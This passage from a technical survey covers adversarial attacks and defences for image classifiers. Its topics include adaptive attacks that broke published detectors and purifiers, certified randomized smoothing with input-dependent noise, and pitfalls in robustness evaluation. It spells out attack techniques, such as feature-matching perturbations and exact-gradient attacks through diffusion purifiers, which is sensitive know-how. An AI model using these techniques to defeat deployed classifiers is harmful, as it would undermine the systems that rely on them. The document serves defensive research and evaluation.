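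*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* used a similar change of target to break a defence by Yin and colleagues. The defence had one detector for each class, and a separate classifier chose which detector would check the input. Yin and colleagues' own attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes. Most of this effort was wasted because only the detector for the predicted class matters. The researchers who re-examined the defence had at first expected it to resist them, but they broke it by aiming for one wrong class at a time. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

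Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) make the clearest claim of a trade-off in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. Their detector, described earlier, tests an input's response to random noise and counts the steps an attack needs to change its label. They argue that natural images have two properties that are hard to imitate together. Random noise rarely changes their label, but a gradient attack changes it within a few steps.

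An ordinary attack leaves the image just past the boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction, so the noise test catches it. Yu and colleagues then made the attacker minimise the effect of noise as well. After about 100 steps of this attack on ImageNet, the noise test could no longer separate attacked images from natural ones. But the attacked images had moved deep into the wrong class, where the step-count test began to detect them. Yu and colleagues called this a "fundamental trade-off" for white-box attackers. Against their strongest attack, the detector caught 49% of attacked images while wrongly rejecting 20% of natural ones. Earlier detectors caught none at the same false-alarm rate.

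The two-dimensional classifier shows why such a trade-off may depend on the bound. An attacker who moves the clean input by 0.133 puts it on the other side of the boundary, at the same distance as before. The step count and the response to noise are then the same as for the clean input. The attacker therefore faces the trade-off only if ε is below 0.133.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tested this detector and twelve other defences, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Nearly all the original papers had included a defence-aware attack. For this detector, the original attack summed four loss terms, which an attacker was unlikely to improve all at once. The code also omitted PGD's sign operation on the gradient, so step sizes varied enormously. At a bound of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% with another,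 whereas changing the loss normally makes a difference of only a few points.

The apparent trade-off therefore came at least partly from a poor attack. An attack that optimises a weighted sum of losses may fail because no perturbation meets all the attacker's goals, or only because summing the losses is a bad way to find one. The same paper describes a simpler approach that beats many detectors. The attacker picks a natural image of another class and perturbs the input until its features inside the network match that image's features. Any trace that the defender computes from those features then looks natural too. A small ε may prevent a close match, so some trade-off could remain, but a defender would need a much stronger attack than those in the original papers to show it.

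### From detection to classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that estimating the attack bound is easier than mitigating the attack. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on a clean input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier whose robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε.

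1. Run the detector on the received input x′. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search for any input within ε/2 of x′ that it does not reject, and use the label of that input.

Suppose the attacker has moved x to x′, a distance of at most ε/2. The search always succeeds, because x itself is close enough to x′ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input, but that input is within ε/2 of x′ and so within ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

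An estimator of perturbation size becomes a detector if the defender rejects inputs with an estimate above some threshold and otherwise uses the static model's label. The estimates don't have to be exact. Suppose the error is never more than e, the threshold is e, and the static model labels a clean input x correctly. The estimate for x is then at most e, so the defender accepts it. If x is more than 2e from the decision boundary, any perturbation that changes the label is larger than 2e, so the estimate for the perturbed input is above e and the defender rejects it. In the two-dimensional example, an estimator with an error below 0.033 would be accurate enough.

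Suppose an estimator this accurate for every perturbation up to 8/255 were placed in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labels 95% of clean images correctly. If nearly all of those images were far enough from the boundary, the construction would give a classifier with almost 95% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best result at that bound without extra training data was about 79%, so reliably telling zero from non-zero perturbations would have been a breakthrough in classification as well.

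Tramèr used the same comparison to check the published results for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 bound of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a bound of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they held for all attacks.

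The theorem still allows for a reliable estimator. The search in the second step is intractable for a neural network, so such an estimator could exist without giving anyone a usable robust classifier. Whether this explains the detectors' results is an open question. Tramèr doubts it, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does, and the construction needs no extra data.

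The factor of two also gives the defender an advantage, because detecting attacks at 8/255 is about as hard as classifying correctly at 4/255, which is easier than classifying correctly at 8/255. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern, with 37% for a detector at 8/255 and 39% for a classifier at 4/255.

The proof also needs a measure of attack size that obeys the triangle inequality, as norms do. The usual measure for stickers and patches, the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, does not obey it. The theorem is about worst-case attacks, so it does not rule out an estimator that works only while attackers are unaware of it.

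### Accidental and deliberate errors

Small errors in the estimate seem harmless. SOAP benefited from a budget slightly above ε, and small random changes to DiffPure's noise level did no harm, though larger errors reduced its accuracy. The attacker had no influence over the error in any of these tests.

Lo and Patel measured each branch's accuracy on videos that the attacker had perturbed specifically for that branch.

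| Branch | Clean videos | PGD | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| For clean videos | 83.7% | 21.3% | 13.5% |
| For norm-bounded attacks | 79.0% | 46.4% | 7.7% |
| For physical-style attacks | 83.0% | 23.5% | 65.6% |

When the attacker computed a PGD perturbation for the right branch but the video went through a wrong one, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.9% or 52.3%, because the perturbation no longer suited the network. When the attacker had prepared for the wrong branch, accuracy was 21.3% or 23.5%. For rectangles, using a wrong branch reduced accuracy from 65.6% to 56.6% or 48.2% when the attacker had prepared for the right branch, and to 13.5% or 7.7% when the attacker had prepared for the wrong one.

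A defender can reduce the effect of these errors by avoiding abrupt changes in treatment. MultiBN mixes its branches, SSNI changes the noise gradually and DOC applies partial counterattacks, so a small change in the signal causes only a small change in the treatment. An attacker therefore gains little by moving an input just across a threshold. Gradual changes give no protection against an attacker who can shift the signal by a large amount.

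### Assumptions of the four designs

Defences that estimate the perturbation size still make assumptions about ε. SOAP's search has an upper limit, and SSNI's noise levels depend on the attack the defender expects. The table compares what the designs usually require. Its secrecy column lists what the attacker must not know, or must fail to exploit, for the reported gains to hold.

| Design | Knowledge of ε | Knowledge of the norm | What must stay secret | If ε is larger than expected |
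|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | An assumed value, or settings tuned at one | Usually, for the budget or the tuning | The correction procedure | The correction may be too weak, and nothing warns the defender |
| Search on each input | An upper limit for the search | For the limit on the correction, though SOAP also resisted ℓ2 attacks | The auxiliary loss and the correction procedure | The search stops at its limit and underestimates the attack |
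| Measure once, then set the treatment | A range of attacks for calibration | Often, because the trace and the best treatment vary with the norm | The measurement and how it sets the treatment | The treatment reaches its maximum and may be too weak |
| Detect, then correct | Often none for the threshold, but an expected range for the correction | For corrections with a norm limit, but not for those that move the embedding | The signal, the threshold and the correction | The detector may still flag the input, but the correction may be too weak |

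## Guarantees when the strength of a defence depends on the input

Tests can only show that particular attackers failed to manipulate a defence's estimate. A certified defence has a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes its answer. The standard form of randomised smoothing, the most widely used certified method for large networks, adds noise of the same strength to every input.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

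Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee on which most later work builds. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all with an ordinary classifier f, and returns the most common label. Let p be a lower bound on that label's share of the votes. No change with an ℓ2 size below

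R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

If an attacker moves the input by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes from this move while still giving the top label a share p beforehand. This worst case has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, and the share after the move is

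Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof covers the worst case, so it needs no assumption about f.

With p = 0.9, R is about 0.32 for σ = 0.25 and 0.64 for σ = 0.5. Doubling the noise doubles the radius only if p stays the same, and p usually falls because stronger noise hides the details that identify the class. If p falls below about 0.74 at σ = 0.5, the radius is smaller than at σ = 0.25. Stronger noise also lowers accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

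Weak noise limits the radius, because the defender can only estimate p from a sample. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the defender can conclude only that p is above 0.99993 (with a 0.1% chance of error), so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. The reason for choosing σ separately for each input is that images far from a decision boundary would benefit from more noise and images close to one from less.

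The radius R is the size of perturbation that the smoothed classifier can withstand, not an estimate of the perturbation the attacker used. The two-dimensional classifier is linear, so smoothing leaves its labels unchanged and R is exactly the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. For the attacked input (0.2, 0.5), this distance is 0.045, although the attacker moved the input by 0.14. The certificate is valid because every input within 0.045 gets the same label, but that label is wrong. A defender can be sure that the clean input would have had the same label only if the perturbation was smaller than R, and knowing that again requires a limit on ε.

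### Choosing σ separately for each input

The proof for randomized smoothing compares two noise distributions with the same σ, one centred on the original input and one on the altered input. If the defender calculates σ from the input, the attacker's change can also change σ, so the proof no longer applies. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) identifies this as a possible flaw in several input-dependent smoothing methods.

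Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ for each input by maximising the radius R. They keep the classifier fixed and take gradient steps on σ, starting from the value used in training. This lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.37 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.42 for another.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) gives a counterexample to certificates obtained this way. Suppose a classifier in two dimensions assigns class 1 to points within a distance of 1 from the origin and class 0 to all others. For the point (50, 0), the optimiser keeps raising σ because nearly all the noisy copies belong to class 0. At σ = 20, the formula gives a radius of about 77. The origin lies within this radius, so it should also get class 0. But if the optimiser starts at σ = 0.25 for the origin,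 it lowers σ further, and the origin gets class 1. The certificate would have held with σ = 20 at both points, because the origin would then have got class 0.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a memory to keep the certificates consistent.

1. The defender stores each input with its label and its certified ball, the region within its radius.
2. If a new input falls inside a stored ball with a different label, it takes the stored label, and its own ball shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
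3. If it falls outside but the two balls overlap, the new ball shrinks until they no longer do.

This procedure raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8%. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that are classified correctly and have a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. Also choosing σ per input during training raised certified accuracy to 50.4%. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 49.0%, 53.6% and 58.4%.

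Alfarra and colleagues never found two conflicting balls in their experiments, so the memory did not change any results. Súkeník and colleagues reply that this is because the test images are far apart. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a defender could give every image a radius of 4 or 5 without creating a conflict, but those radii would be meaningless as a measure of robustness. They also point out that the labels depend on the order in which inputs arrive, and that two phones with the same classifier but separate memories could produce contradictory certificates.

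The memory also gives little protection against the usual attack, in which the defender never receives the clean image. If no stored ball is nearby, the memory makes no correction, and the altered image can get a different label from the clean one. Ordinary smoothing protects the clean image's label even if nobody has submitted that image.

### How quickly σ may vary

Súkeník and colleagues also worked out how much σ can change before a certificate becomes impossible. Let σ₀ be the noise level at the original input, σ₁ a lower level at the altered input, and N the number of input values. If nothing is known about the classifier except p, there can be no certificate when

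σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p)/N))

The right-hand side approaches 1 as N grows, so images with more pixels allow less variation. The table gives the slightly stricter limits from the full theorem.

| Dataset | Values per image | Lowest σ₁/σ₀ at p = 0.9 | Lowest σ₁/σ₀ at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

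The reason is that the length of a random noise vector hardly varies in high dimensions. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. At σ = 0.45 the length is about 24.9. The two sets of noisy copies barely overlap even when they come from the same image, so a classifier could give nearly every copy in one set a different label from nearly every copy in the other. The limits in the table apply even when the attacker barely changes the input. Certifying a larger radius requires σ to stay even closer to its original value.

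A valid certificate is possible if σ changes slowly enough everywhere. Súkeník and colleagues raise σ for images that are far from their 20 nearest training images, and let it change by about 1% or 2% per unit of ℓ2 distance. Certified accuracy improved at base σ values of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because some images now had radii above the maximum possible with a constant σ, but it was generally worse at 0.5. Clean accuracy did not change significantly.

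### Certifying the choice of noise level

The limits on variation do not matter if σ is constant throughout the certified region. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the defender choose a noise level from a short list (0.25, 0.5 and 1 for CIFAR-10) and then certify that choice.

1. A first network looks at many noisy copies of the input and votes for a noise level. All these copies have the same fixed noise, at least as strong as the highest level on the list.
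2. The standard formula gives a radius R_σ within which this vote cannot change.
3. A second network classifies new copies at the chosen level, which gives a radius R_c for the label.
4. The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Within R_σ, the second stage is ordinary smoothing with a constant σ, so the original theorem applies. Beyond that radius, σ can change by any amount. Suppose the first network uses σ = 1 and gives the level 0.5 a share of 0.8, while the second gives the top label a share of 0.9. Then R_σ is 0.84 and R_c is 0.64, so the final radius is 0.64. If the first share were 0.6, R_σ and the final radius would both be 0.25.

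To train the first network, Sun and colleagues calculate the certified radius of each training image at every noise level on the list. The network learns to favour the levels with the largest radii. It therefore estimates how much noise an image can tolerate, and its training involves no attacks.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The results for fixed levels come from an existing classifier, and those for dual smoothing come from a version of it fine-tuned at the chosen levels.

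| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for all | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 for all | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| 1 for all | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Chosen per input | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Dual smoothing beat the previous best input-dependent method at most radii, with 45.3% accuracy against 39.2% at a radius of 0.5. Its advantage over fixed noise levels is more limited. Using a σ of 0.5 for every input did better at every radius in the table up to 1.25, even without fine-tuning. Choosing σ for each input lets one system keep reasonable accuracy at small radii and still certify some images at large ones. Dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds to certify an image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

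These radii are small compared with the attack bounds used in the empirical tests. An ℓ2 radius of 1.75 is just large enough to contain every perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, and dual smoothing certified 8.8% of images at that radius.

### Accounting for several noisy looks

Dual smoothing needs a choice that stays constant, whereas *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) lets an early step influence a later one freely, provided that both receive the input only with noise added. The method, ARS, uses accounting from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a random output can reveal about the data behind it. If an output reveals little about a small change to the input, an attacker cannot use that change to control the output.

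Suppose step i sees the input through noise of level σ_i. How easily an observer could detect an attack of ℓ2 size r from this step's output depends on the ratio r/σ_i. For k steps together, the ratio is

μ = √(r²/σ₁² + … + r²/σ_k²)

even if each step depends on the results of the earlier ones. The certified radius, in the same simplified form as before, is therefore

R = Φ⁻¹(p) / √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²)

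Two looks with noise of about 0.71 each give the same radius as one look with noise of 0.5. Processing a noisy look cannot reveal more about the input, so it does not reduce the radius. The defender can therefore adapt the second look to the first and keep the same radius as with two unrelated looks at the same noise levels. The attacker can still influence the first step, but the radius already accounts for the largest effect this could have.

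Lyu and colleagues use two steps against ℓ∞ attacks.

1. Add noise of level σ₁ to the image. A network looks at the result and produces a mask w, with a weight between 0 and 1 for every input value.
2. Multiply the original image by the mask, which darkens the parts that seem irrelevant, and add noise of level σ₂‖w‖₂/√d, where d is the number of values.
3. Average the two noisy images, with weights that minimise the remaining noise, and classify the result.
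4. Repeat the whole procedure many times and take the majority.

The second look can have less noise because the mask weakens the attack. An ℓ∞ attacker who may change each value by r can move the full image by up to r√d in ℓ2 distance, but the masked image by only up to r‖w‖₂. If the total budget is equivalent to σ = 0.5, and the mask keeps a quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero, the second look has noise of 0.35, compared with 0.71 without the mask. After averaging, the noise in the values the mask keeps is about 0.32, compared with 0.5 for ordinary smoothing with the same guarantee.

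Lyu and colleagues tested the mask on CIFAR-10 images that they placed at the edges of larger, irrelevant background images. They also tested it on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, where the task was to decide whether the mouth was slightly open.

| Task | σ | Measure | Ordinary smoothing | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no background | 1 | Clean accuracy | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10 on 96 × 96 backgrounds | 1 | Clean accuracy | 33.8% | 56.3% |
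| CelebA mouths | 0.5 | Certified at ℓ∞ 0.004 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 1 | Certified at ℓ∞ 0.005 | 21.7% | 23.1% |

The gains are large where most of the image is irrelevant and small on ordinary datasets. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 200 images, so the difference in the first row amounts to two or three images. The certified ℓ∞ radii are also tiny, since 0.004 is about one step in pixel intensity. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing.

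The mask does not help against ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker can put the whole perturbation into the visible part. Sun and colleagues criticise ARS for this and for leaving little freedom to adapt the noise to each input, since it divides a fixed noise budget between the steps.

### Guided diffusion with a fixed total budget

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends ARS to a diffusion purifier and relaxes the requirement to fix every noise level in advance. The purifier starts from pure noise and turns it into an image over 20 steps. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean image, the defender moves this prediction part of the way towards the received image, and the model adds fresh noise. Because of this noise, each step counts as another noisy look at the received image.

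The diffusion model sets how much fresh noise is added to each pixel, so the privacy loss from each use of the received image depends on the earlier steps. A privacy filter, a tool from differential privacy, keeps a running total of this loss. Once another use would push the total over a limit, the defender stops using the received image and finishes from the image generated so far. The limit depends only on a σ chosen beforehand, so the certified radius is the same as for ordinary smoothing at that σ.

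Shpilevskiy and colleagues measured certified accuracy at radius zero on 250 ImageNet images. This is the share of images given the right label by a clear enough majority to receive a certificate. At σ = 1.5, the best version reached 46.8%, compared with 38.4% for a method that adds noise once and removes it in one step. But an unguided purifier that takes several steps reached 45.6%, which is three images fewer. At σ = 1, the one-step method was best, at 62.0%.

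The same accounting can include training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats training and classification as one random procedure, so a certificate can cover changes to both the training data and the input.

### Which estimators could have a certificate

A defender can certify almost any of the empirical defences by adding noise of fixed strength σ to copies of the received image, running the whole defence on each noisy copy and taking the majority vote. This works because Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier f, including one that contains a complete purifier with its own estimator. The certified radius depends on σ and on the share p of noisy copies that receive the majority label, so a better defence increases the radius only by raising p.

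The estimators would work badly in this arrangement because they would mostly measure the defender's own noise. FADDefend switches to its strong treatment at an estimated noise of 2.13 pixel levels, but smoothing with σ = 0.25 adds about 64 levels, so almost every copy would get the strong treatment. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with SOAP would also take about 1.7 hours if its search multiplied the 12 seconds of ordinary smoothing by 518, the factor Croce and colleagues measured.

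If the estimator uses the received image directly, as in SSNI, the noise level changes with the attack. In the earlier example, a rise of 20 in the score norm moved an average image from 50 steps of noise to 73. Relative to the image, the noise at 73 steps is more than 40% stronger, while Súkeník and colleagues' limits allow a change of only a few per cent for CIFAR-10. The defender could restrict SSNI to a few noise levels and certify the choice as in dual smoothing. But a certified choice is the same for the clean image and every attacked version within the radius, so it cannot vary with the size of the attack.

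ARS allows the first step to respond to an attack, but only slightly. Suppose the first step's noise level, σ₁, is 0.71 and the attack has an ℓ2 size of 0.5, the usual bound for CIFAR-10. Any test that uses a single noisy image from the first step and wrongly flags 5% of clean images can then detect at most 17% of attacked ones. More noise in the first step would lower this limit, while less noise would use more of the budget and shrink the certified radius.

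Both methods can therefore certify adaptation to an image's content, such as finding the object or judging how much noise the image tolerates. They can adapt very little to an estimate of the attack, because the guarantee requires the estimator to respond in nearly the same way to clean and attacked inputs. Detect-then-correct defences face the same conflict, because their gates are useful only if they treat attacked inputs differently from clean ones.

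Guarantees are also harder to obtain for defences that correct an image by gradient steps. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an extended form of ARS might cover the reverse attack, the anti-adversary layer and AID-purifier, using methods for training networks privately, which add noise to every gradient. But the reverse attack takes 40 steps, each of which uses the received image. If a total budget equivalent to σ = 0.5 were split equally among them, each step would need noise of about σ = 3.2, more than three times the full range of pixel values.

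## How the robustness of these defences is measured

Few defences that adjust to an attack have a certificate of robustness, so most are judged by their robust accuracy under the attacks tried so far. For test-time defences, better attacks have often lowered this accuracy by tens of percentage points, and the original tests have repeatedly had the same few faults.

### Nine defences under the same scrutiny

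Croce and colleagues selected nine defences that run an iterative computation on each input. The attacker knew the procedure and the weights of every network involved, but not the state of the random number generator. All the main tests used CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, except for one defence tested at 2/255. They mainly used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and combined it with BPDA, EOT or transfer attacks to suit each defence.

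Besides the four fixed-budget defences and SOAP, the nine include the score-based purifier of Yoon, Hwang and Lee; SODEF, which adds a layer that solves a differential equation; closed-loop control, which corrects the network's internal activations; and a purifier by Qian and colleagues, which takes a single gradient step. In the table, the overstatement is the reported robust accuracy minus the re-evaluated accuracy, and the gain is the re-evaluated accuracy minus that of the static model. Both are in percentage points.

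| Defence | Time relative to static model | Attack | Overstatement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | Transferred APGD | 5.6 | −1.7 |
| One-step purifier | 4× | APGD | 52.5 | +4.9 |
| Anti-adversary layer | 8× | RayS | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| AID-purifier | 40× | APGD, BPDA | 8.9 | −5.5 |
| Hedge defence | 46× | Transferred APGD, BPDA, EOT | 4.7 | −2.0 |
| Closed-loop control (at 2/255) | 59× | APGD, BPDA | 28.9 | +5.6 |
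| Score-based purifier | 176× | APGD, EOT | 36.0 | +33.7 |
| Reverse attack | 407× | APGD, BPDA, EOT | 5.4 | −1.0 |
| SOAP | 518× | APGD, BPDA | 47.3 | +3.7 |

Every reported robustness figure was too high, and the re-evaluation cut it by more than half for four defences. Four defences made their static model less robust than it was on its own.

The gains depend on the static model each defence is added to. Five of the defences were added to a network that was already robust, and none improved its robustness. The other four were added to networks with a robust accuracy of 7.7% or less, where almost any disturbance of the attack helps. The score-based purifier helped most, but it reached only 33.7%. The adversarially trained networks used to test the hedge defence reached between 45% and 63% without a test-time defence.

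The developers of closed-loop control had argued that a defence-aware attack was infeasible. Their method adds offsets to the activations in each layer, and they reasoned that an attacker would have to steer these offsets towards zero. Croce and colleagues replied that the defence can also fail with offsets that are not zero. They simply held the offsets fixed when computing the gradient. With this crude approximation, the same 20-step PGD attack lowered robust accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD lowered it to 5.6%. (The 34.5% comes from their own reproduction, since the original paper had reported about 50%.)

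### Six recommendations

Croce and colleagues extended the general advice of Carlini and colleagues with steps for defences that compute at test time.

1. Transfer attacks from the static model, and consider other models as sources too. Pass on the perturbations with the highest loss, including those that failed to fool the source model.
2. Check with several black-box attacks that the defence is more robust than its static model. At least one should use class probabilities and one only labels.
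3. Attack the full defence with gradients wherever possible, using several losses and restarts.
4. If the gradients fail, use BPDA and try more than one approximation. Against SOAP, averaging gradients over the intermediate images worked well.
5. If the defence is random, use EOT or fix the random seed at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it does more damage than the ordinary ones.

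The last step checks that the defence-aware attack does at least as much damage as the ordinary one. An attacker who knows about a defence can still ignore it and run the ordinary attack, so a defence-aware attack that does less damage must be badly designed. In the original tests of the reverse attack and AID-purifier, the defence-aware attacks did less damage than the ordinary ones.

The attacks used only techniques from earlier work, but no single attack was best against all nine defences. A standard attack package therefore cannot replace the list, and one such package itself caused a fault.

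### Failed attacks that return the clean image

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when an attack fails, which inflated the reported gain of the reverse attack. This default matters when a tester computes the attack on the static model and passes the resulting images to a defence. It does not distort results for the static model itself, where a failed attack counts as a correct answer anyway.

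SODEF passes features from an adversarially trained network through a differential equation with stable equilibrium points, which should correct disturbed features. On 1,000 images, the static network had a robust accuracy of 53.9% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues then gave the resulting images to SODEF, which classified 60.9% correctly. This apparent gain of seven points was measured on a set that included 539 clean images, because AutoAttack had failed on those images and left them unchanged.

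They repeated the test with APGD, using 100 steps and several losses. This time they tested SODEF on the perturbed version of every image, whether or not it had fooled the static network. SODEF's accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below that of the static network. At an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, SODEF's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 58.2%, again slightly below the static network's 59.1%.

A perturbation that fails against the static model can still succeed against the defence, because it brings the input close to the decision boundary. In the two-dimensional example, an attacker with ε = 0.05 can move the clean input (0.3, 0.4) only to (0.25, 0.45), which lowers the score from 0.2 to 0.05 and leaves the label correct. If the defence then moves the input by 0.03 in the wrong direction, the score falls by another 0.09 to −0.04, and the label becomes wrong. AutoAttack would have returned the clean input, which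 still scores 0.11 after the same move, so the tester would miss the error.

AutoAttack has a related weakness as a source of transferred attacks. After finding a wrong label, it does not further increase the model's confidence in that label, so even its successful attacks may lie just past the decision boundary, where a small correction can undo them.

### The gap between BPDA and better gradients

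The choice of gradient can matter even more. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* tests DiffPure with its usual shared noise level. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.9% under BPDA with EOT and 48.0% under PGD with EOT. The purifier, classifier and bound were the same. The main difference was that BPDA computed gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, while PGD computed them through an approximation of the purification.

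A small example shows how BPDA can go wrong. Suppose a purifier moves every input to the nearest multiple of (0.3, 0.4), measured by ordinary distance. The classifier's score after purification is then

0.24x₁ + 0.32x₂

so an attacker should lower both values. BPDA instead uses the gradient of the original score, 2x₁ − x₂, and therefore lowers x₁ and raises x₂. With ε = 0.4, it moves the clean input to (−0.1, 0.8), and the purified score rises from 0.20 to 0.23. An attacker with the right gradient moves the input to (−0.1, 0), where the purified score is −0.024 and the label is wrong. A tester who used only BPDA would conclude that the purifier had made the input safe.

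BPDA works well when a purifier's output stays close to its input, as with PixelDefend. A diffusion purifier adds strong noise and regenerates much of the detail, so a small change in the input affects the output much less directly.

Testers used approximations because exact gradients need a lot of memory. Ordinary back-propagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, and DiffPure takes about 100 steps. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving another differential equation numerically. The method is exact in theory, but the numerical solver introduces errors.

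In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process, in which the attacker removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and differentiates through them directly. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 74.4% with the adjoint method to 46.8% with the surrogate. Even with the surrogate gradients, AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with EOT, leaving DiffPure at 63.6%, almost 17 points higher. At an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, the difference between the two attacks was only about two points.

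Their protocol for diffusion purifiers uses PGD with EOT instead of AutoAttack, and back-propagates through the whole defence if memory allows. If it doesn't, they recommend the surrogate process over the adjoint method. Their experiments used 200 attack steps, 20 samples for each gradient and 512 images. The 48.0% for DiffPure comes from this protocol with surrogate gradients, so it is still an approximation.

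### Exact gradients through long purifiers

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, made exact gradients practical by recomputing results instead of storing them. The attacker runs the purification once and saves only the intermediate images and the random noise. The attacker then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time, taking its gradient, and multiplying the gradients together by the chain rule. This roughly doubles the running time, but the memory needed on the graphics processor no longer grows with the number of steps. In their test on a purifier with 1,500 steps, ordinary back-propagation ran out of memory after 150 steps.

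An attack using exact gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 41.8%, while one using BPDA, which approximates gradients, left it at 86.1%. Robust accuracy fell from 49.8% to 6.1% for the 1,500-step purifier, which uses an energy-based model (a network that assigns low energy to natural images).

A test can also lose the exact gradient by accident. Many purifiers take steps of the form

z_new = z − η ∇A(z)

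where A is the auxiliary loss and η the step length. A small change in z alters z_new directly, and also alters it through the gradient ∇A. The derivative of the step is therefore I − η∇²A, where I is the identity and ∇²A contains the second derivatives. Wesego and Rooshenas point out that PyTorch, the software most researchers use, treats the inner gradient as a constant unless the programmer sets an option. The second term then disappears and only I remains, so an attack that seems to differentiate through the purifier is really BPDA.

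They found this fault in the tests of CLIPure, which purifies images for CLIP by optimisation at test time. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions were 91.1% and 88.0%, but both scored 0.0% with the option set correctly.

The table lists these comparisons, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. GDMP is one of the diffusion purifiers that SSNI extends, and DISCO is a purifier that does not use diffusion.

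| Defence | Tested by | Weaker gradient | Better gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 81.5% (BPDA) | 46.8% (surrogate) |
| DiffPure | Du and colleagues | 86.1% (BPDA) | 41.8% (exact) |
| GDMP | Lee and Kim | 75.6% (BPDA) | 24.1% (surrogate) |
| Energy-based purifier | Du and colleagues | 49.8% (BPDA) | 6.1% (exact) |
| DISCO | Lee and Kim | 47.2% (BPDA) | 0.0% (direct) |
| SODEF | Lee and Kim | 57.8% (adjoint) | 49.3% (exact) |
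| CLIPure, two versions | Wesego and Rooshenas | 91.1% and 88.0% (detached) | 0.0% for both |

### Where exact gradients are the weaker choice

Exact gradients do not always give the strongest attack. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compressed and decompressed ImageNet photographs before classifying them, in the hope that this would remove the perturbation. One learned compressor, Hyperprior, appeared almost immune to PGD with exact gradients. At 4/255, accuracy was 78.8%, within a fraction of a point of accuracy on clean images. When they instead computed gradients through a second network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

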